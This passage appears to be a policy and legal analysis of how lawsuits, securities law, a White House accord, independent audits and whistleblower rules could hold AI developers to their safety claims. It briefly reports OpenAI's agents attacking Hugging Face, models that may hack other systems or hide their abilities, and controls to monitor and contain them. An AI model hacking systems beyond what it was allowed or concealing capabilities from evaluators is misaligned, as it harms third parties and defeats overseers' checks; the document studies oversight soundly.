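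ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and a fraud claim against OpenAI. Florida therefore alleges both false claims and a dangerous product. The claims are mostly about what ChatGPT does to its users, and Florida can use their conversations as evidence. Parents plainly care whether a product is safe for their children, so materiality is much less of an obstacle than it would be for Pellam's test.

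One allegation is closer to Pellam's case. Florida alleges that OpenAI spent only one week evaluating GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Members of the team responsible for testing catastrophic risks later said that the process had been "squeezed". OpenAI had signed the White House commitments before the release, but they required tests without setting a minimum length, so a company that rushed its tests may have been reckless without breaking them.

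Boone counted at least eight other states suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice. The states also accuse the company of deception, but largely over how the chatbot behaves, such as feigning compassion. A state could win such a case without proving that OpenAI had broken a published safety commitment.

#### The attorneys general's letter

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face incident. They argued that OpenAI's inability to control its models might pose an imminent risk to their states. They also said the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not identify a promise it had failed to keep.

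The letter still helps anyone trying to prove a false assurance. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve 11 kinds of records, including its safety procedures for evaluations and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. They warned that destroying relevant material could lead to court sanctions. An internal message asking for a safeguard that the company publicly claimed to have would be very strong evidence, and without such a warning a company might routinely delete it.

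They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, and that it pause evaluations in which its models attempted advanced hacking until it could run them safely. These demands were made in a letter, not a court order.

#### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported.

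This is the first known FTC inquiry that could test the argument lawyers made in 2023. The agency could compare what the companies told the public about their safeguards with what their records show. It could also bring a case that doesn't depend on the companies' promises, because it can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The subpoenas do not show which theory the FTC prefers, and by early December the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

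The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 on AI accuracy has little bearing on a claim by Pellam that it tested its model. The proposal concerns the accuracy of what AI systems produce. Such a claim is a statement by the company about itself, and the ordinary rules on deception already apply to it.

#### The advocacy groups' suit

Four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, also used California's Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order but no money.

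The groups quote executives' warnings that AI could cause catastrophe, and their main argument is that these warnings are true. Dario Amodei, for example, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups argue that if the companies believe this and have no reliable way to control their systems, they should not be allowed to continue. The case is therefore mainly about danger, and a developer could lose it even if it had kept every voluntary commitment.

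Unlike the state, the groups can sue under this law only if they have themselves lost money or property. Californian voters imposed this restriction on private suits two years after *Kasky*. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet the requirement by showing that it had to divert staff or funds to deal with the conduct, but the cost of the lawsuit itself does not count. Kasky probably could not bring his case today unless he had bought the shoes because of Nike's claims.

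### How a prospectus creates liability

Investors have stronger rights than customers over some of the same statements. Before an American company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

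Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or, normally, that they read the document. The company has almost no defence if the statement was false and material. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to ask for Pellam's test records before they sign.

Safety claims are also more likely to be material to investors. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A hospital may not care whether Pellam tested its model for biological-weapons risk, but Pellam's shareholders would care about a lawsuit, a recall or a ban on its main product.

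Suppose Pellam sells 50 million shares at $100 each, and its prospectus repeats the claim that it tests every model. The price falls to $90 when investors learn that it skipped a test. Unless Pellam can show that something else caused the fall, it could owe investors up to $500 million. That liability would deter it from skipping a test to save $20 million if the chance of detection was above 4%. But if the price did not fall, investors would have no losses to recover, however dangerous it was to skip the test.

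#### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic amended its registration statement on 10 November 2026. According to Platkin LLP, the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. This warning protects Anthropic because investors would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told. But it can also hurt the company in other lawsuits. Two days after it appeared, the advocacy groups quoted it in their complaint as evidence of danger.

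A warning protects a company less if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook warned investors that other people might misuse its users' data when it already knew Cambridge Analytica had done so. It paid $100 million in 2019 to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. By the same reasoning, Pellam could not safely write that it "may fail to follow" its safety framework if it had already skipped a test.

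Pellam also could not necessarily protect itself by beginning the sentence with "we believe". The Supreme Court considered this in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company whose registration statement said it believed its contracts were lawful. The court held that a sincere opinion is not false simply because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, such as that its own lawyers disagreed. "We believe that we comply with our safety framework" could therefore mislead investors if nobody had checked, or if the head of safety had objected.

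Congress shields many of a company's forecasts and statements of future plans from private lawsuits if the company labels them properly and adds meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A developer's promises about how it will test future models could therefore receive closer scrutiny when it goes public than they would a few years later, although courts can still take clear warnings into account.

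### Vale's dam safety declarations

The SEC can also sue over safety claims in other documents, including sustainability reports, which companies often write for a general audience. Its case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company whose shares trade in New York, is a close precedent for a case against an AI developer that claims to have run tests that it did not run.

In January 2019 a Vale dam near Brumadinho collapsed, releasing a flood of mining waste that killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that outside specialists had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC alleged in 2022 that Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet international safety standards. It also alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent stability certificates, and used them to mislead investors, local communities and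 the Brazilian government.

Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, of which $25 million was a penalty and the rest was profit and interest. That was far less than the roughly $7 billion it had agreed in 2021 to pay the state of Minas Gerais for damage from the disaster.

Vale's specific claims about certificates made the case easier to bring. The SEC could compare the claim that every dam was certified with evidence of how Vale had obtained the certificates. If Vale had written only that it valued safety, the SEC would have had to prove that a general sentiment was false. Pellam's test records would allow a similar comparison between claims and evidence.

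But the case also shows that securities enforcement can come late. The SEC sued three years after the collapse, which had given investigators a reason to examine the audits. Similarly, the SEC charged Boeing with misleading investors about the safety of its 737 MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the charges in 2022. A false claim about a biological-weapons test might also stay hidden until a comparable disaster happened.

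### Why suits over ethics codes often fail

Most large companies publish an ethics code, and shareholders often sue over it after a scandal. They argue that the company misled them by advertising rules that its managers were breaking. Courts frequently dismiss these suits before the shareholders can obtain any internal documents.

Hewlett-Packard's code is a well-known example. The company had promoted its high ethical standards, and in 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had broken them. The share price fell and investors sued. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against the investors because the code was "inherently aspirational", meaning that it set out how people at the company should behave without claiming that they always did. The court also worried that a contrary ruling would turn every breach of a code into securities fraud. Listed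 companies could not avoid that risk by publishing nothing, because American stock market rules require them to have such codes.

Another appeals court dismissed a suit against Cigna, a health insurer, in 2019. Cigna had written that its policies were designed to comply with the rules on government health insurance, but regulators later penalised it for serious failures. The judges considered Cigna's statements too tentative and generic for investors to rely on.

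Courts could treat a frontier safety framework the same way. A developer would point to words such as "aim" and "may", and to the section reserving its right to change its approach. It could add that SB 53 requires it to publish a framework, much as stock market rules require an ethics code. That last argument should fail when the framework describes what the company has already done, because no law requires a developer to claim falsely that it has run a test.

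Courts are more willing to let a case continue when a company makes specific claims about its conduct. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety came first and published accident figures to support this. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the figures were false and that the company had put production ahead of safety. A federal judge refused to dismiss their case, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million.

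A judge would therefore probably dismiss a claim based on the promise in Pellam's framework to "develop AI responsibly" but allow one in the same lawsuit based on its statement that Pellam tests every model. For the second claim to survive, however, shareholders usually need specific evidence that the statement was false before they can demand Pellam's records. Without an employee willing to talk or an investigation that has already produced documents, they would know only what Pellam had published.

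## Independent audits, the White House accord and reports by employees (2025 to 2026)

An investor who suspects that Pellam skipped its biological-weapons test usually has no evidence to show a judge, because the test records are inside the company. An auditor the company lets in can ask for those records, and some employees already know what they contain. In September 2026, six AI companies promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about how one of them had communicated with an outside evaluator.

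### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The name uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Duball calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

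Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four things that each company should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
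4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Listed companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm checks the result, and a committee of directors is told of any problems. But American law also requires listed companies to publish the outside firm's opinion, and a supervisory body inspects the auditing firms. The accord does not appear to require either.

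The third step might not reveal Pellam's missing test. An auditor checking whether Pellam's controls work will look for the test only if they count testing before release as a control. The accord does not call for auditors to check whether a company has kept the promises in its own safety framework.

The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. The White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text leaves room for a later law with the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps". The Associated Press also noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

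A company that tells customers an independent auditor has checked its controls is still making a factual claim, which the FTC or a state attorney general could investigate.

### What followed by December

Trump said on the day of the signing that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chairman's role links the accord to the FTC, which can sue over deception. The task force has no announced power to penalise a company that breaks the accord.

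The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it also asked the president's science advisers for a report on several kinds of AI risk, including "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told developers to report incidents and had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

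The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed some.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and "aim" to have independent directors meet to review whether it is complying with the accord |

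Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31, never receive a report and still have met the deadline for hiring an auditor. Journalists will be able to find out in January whether each company has hired one, much as they could see in 2025 which companies had missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, but they will find it harder to learn what the auditor may look at.

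Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly objected that the accord also doesn't define the qualifications an assessor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

#### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose

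Two of the six companies had named outside evaluators well before the deadline. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

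Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's position is more complicated than METR's, because Accenture formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the models it is evaluating, although it is far too large to depend on the income from the partnership.

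OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choices and found OpenAI's claim to be fulfilling the accord plausible. But on 12 September Sam Altman had made a stronger pledge, to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argued that the agreements fell short of that pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

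By early December, none of the other four signatories appears to have named an auditor under the accord, and no auditor appears to have published a report under it.

### What a frontier AI audit would examine

The most detailed proposal for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), predates the accord. It defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by outsiders who have deep, secure access to non-public information. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Several co-authors belong to organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a commercial testing company.

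Under this proposal, auditors would test the company's public claims and compare its conduct with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Their access could extend to the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power.

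Such access would have settled some disputes that outsiders could not. OpenAI's computing records would have shown how much of the promised 20% its Superalignment team received. An auditor at Pellam could ask for the log of the biological-weapons test, compare its date with the release date and question the person who was supposed to run the test.

Audits rely on trust to different degrees, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

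| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information the company provides | Mostly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice; a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer unsupported statements by the company | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
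| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions of all | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Only an audit at the highest level rules out serious deception, and nobody can yet perform one. If Pellam forged a complete set of test results, an AAL-2 auditor might not notice. But forging results is much riskier than leaving an old sentence on a website. Several employees would have to take part, the forged results would have to match the computing logs, and a prosecutor might find the forgery later. An AAL-2 audit would have a good chance of catching a company that skipped the test without forging results.

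The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A finding would lapse if the facts behind it changed, for example if the developer altered the model. Boards would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary.

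Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from doing those audits. An equivalent for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" without high standards, and that companies need stronger reasons to agree to audits. They suggest that governments could require audits of the AI they buy.

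### Reviews and certificates so far

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions about its models. Such a review might expose a missing test if the company's argument relied on it, but it does not involve checking the company's records for each promise in its safety framework. Anthropic's current policy provides for a regular outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures. No frontier developer appears to have published the results of an outside audit of compliance with its whole framework.

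Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, are easier to find. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs.

To earn a certificate, a company has to adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible for it, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, and choose controls to address them. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct any problems. The certifier examines the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of the records. It normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment after three years.

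The standard doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, or how dangerous a model may be. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and which of the standard's suggested controls it needs, though it must justify leaving any out. If Pellam's own procedure requires a biological-weapons test, Pellam would still pass unless the certifier happened to sample the release that went without one. In that case the certifier would record a failure, but Pellam could probably keep its certificate by promising to correct the problem.

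The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also used outside certification that checked management systems rather than results, and it had no discernible effect on emissions. A newer American scheme goes further by adding technical tests of AI agents to an established type of security audit. Desai says the testers repeat these tests every quarter.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest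 reports.

They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
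- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the reports were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest ones.

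If 59 plants in 100 broke the limit and auditors reported seven, a plant that broke it had about a 12% chance of being reported, assuming the seven reports were all correct. At that rate, under Becker's condition for deterrence, Pellam, which gains $20 million by skipping its test, would need to face a loss of about $169 million. Cutting the false reports by 80% would raise the chance of being reported to about 82% and lower the necessary loss to $24 million. The European Commission's maximum fine for Pellam, $150 million, is large enough only in the second case.

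#### Auditors whom developers choose

Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as companies in the control group of the Gujarat experiment did. An auditor who finds too many problems can lose the next contract. The problem remains even if the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. It still needs a developer's permission to conduct another evaluation.

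AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did. Many of the Indian auditors were small firms doing cheap, routine work that nobody outside the regulator's office read. METR's main asset is its reputation, and other researchers read its reports closely. But PricewaterhouseCoopers also had a reputation to protect when it approved Facebook's privacy controls.

Copying the experiment exactly would be difficult. Measuring a chimney's emissions takes a day and leaves little room for argument, whereas an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors, and frontier AI has only a handful. The experiment changed several incentives together, so its results don't show which one a government should copy if it can't copy them all. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, which gave the auditors' reports some force.

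The common fund and the repeat checks would transfer more easily. The six signatories could pay in proportion to their revenue into a fund that the task force or another public body controlled. A second team could then re-examine a random sample of each auditor's files. The auditor would not know which files in advance, so it would risk being caught if it approved Pellam without asking for the test log.

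### Objections to audits

Developers can object that audits are themselves a security risk. Anyone who can read the results of a biological-weapons test might leak them, and a visitor with access to a model could help someone steal it. Anthropic sees this sensitivity as a reason for audits. It can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report what they find. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor checking Pellam's promise would need even less information. They would have to know whether and when the test took place and whether the result crossed the threshold, but not the model's instructions for making the weapon.

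Qualified people are also scarce, and the science is young. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found similar doubts about the methods, and about whether the evaluators are independent. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its blind spots could affect the assessment of two of the leading developers. Politics further limits the choice of evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI.

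This objection is serious for audits that certify a model as safe, but weaker for audits of whether a company did what it promised. Working out whether a model is hiding its abilities takes rare expertise, but an experienced accountant with some technical help could compare the date of a test with the date of a release. Desai makes the related point that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither group can assess everything alone.

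The objection that audits give false comfort is harder to answer. TRUSTe's seals and the approval of PIP's breast implants reassured people who would have been safer without them. A hospital that reads "independently audited" on Pellam's website is unlikely to ask which controls the auditor examined. Publishing each audit's scope and assurance level would help governments, insurers and other careful buyers, who can set requirements for both in their contracts. It would do little for ordinary customers, and the accord doesn't appear to require it. Even an audit whose scope and assurance level are unpublished is better than none if the auditor can report a breach to somebody with the power to act on it. If the auditor reports only to the company, the audit may do no more than reassure the public.

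### Employees as a source of evidence

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Auditors have to guess where to look for fraud that an employee may have witnessed.

In 82% of the cases in which the study could identify the employee who exposed the fraud, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Financial rewards encouraged whistleblowing. In health care, where the law often lets whistleblowers share in what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

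Employees have supplied much of what the public knows about broken promises at AI companies. People familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team disclosed how little computing power it had received. Citing company emails, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of that report, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks.

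#### California's whistleblower rules

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. The second protection is more useful to Pellam's tester, who could report the skipped test as a breach of SB 53 without showing that the untested model was dangerous.

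The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

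These rules leave out many people who might know about a false claim. A marketing employee who hears that nobody ran a test the company claimed to have run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because that employee is not responsible for managing safety incidents. SB 53 also leaves out contractors. It doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, and it pays no reward.

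Under securities law, a person whose tip leads to more than $1 million in penalties in an SEC case can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. An employee whose tip about a false claim in Pellam's prospectus led to a $50 million penalty would receive at least $5 million. That might compensate for a lost career, which SB 53 does not attempt to do.

#### The European channel

The EU's AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025. Users can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act.

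Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where European employment law would seldom protect them, so anonymity matters more to them than the ban on retaliation. But anonymity may not be enough, because if only three people at Pellam knew that the test had not taken place, the company could soon work out who had told the AI Office. The Office has not announced any case that began with an employee's report.

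### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

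The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI needs rules about confidential information, and so do audits, because no developer will open its records if staff can share them freely. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule while trying to do their jobs. But OpenAI holds the rule, the messages and the investigation's findings, and it has an interest in how outsiders interpret them.

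Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees now have grounds to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Homewood and colleagues warned in 2025 that staff might withhold information from a reviewer for fear of retaliation. SB 53 might not have protected a conversation with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

OpenAI signed its agreement with METR and the other assessors five weeks later. Such an agreement could remove much of the doubt by stating what employees may tell the assessors, letting employees speak without a manager present, and forbidding the company to punish them for it. Lawmakers could do the same for every developer by extending SB 53's protection to reports made to independent auditors.
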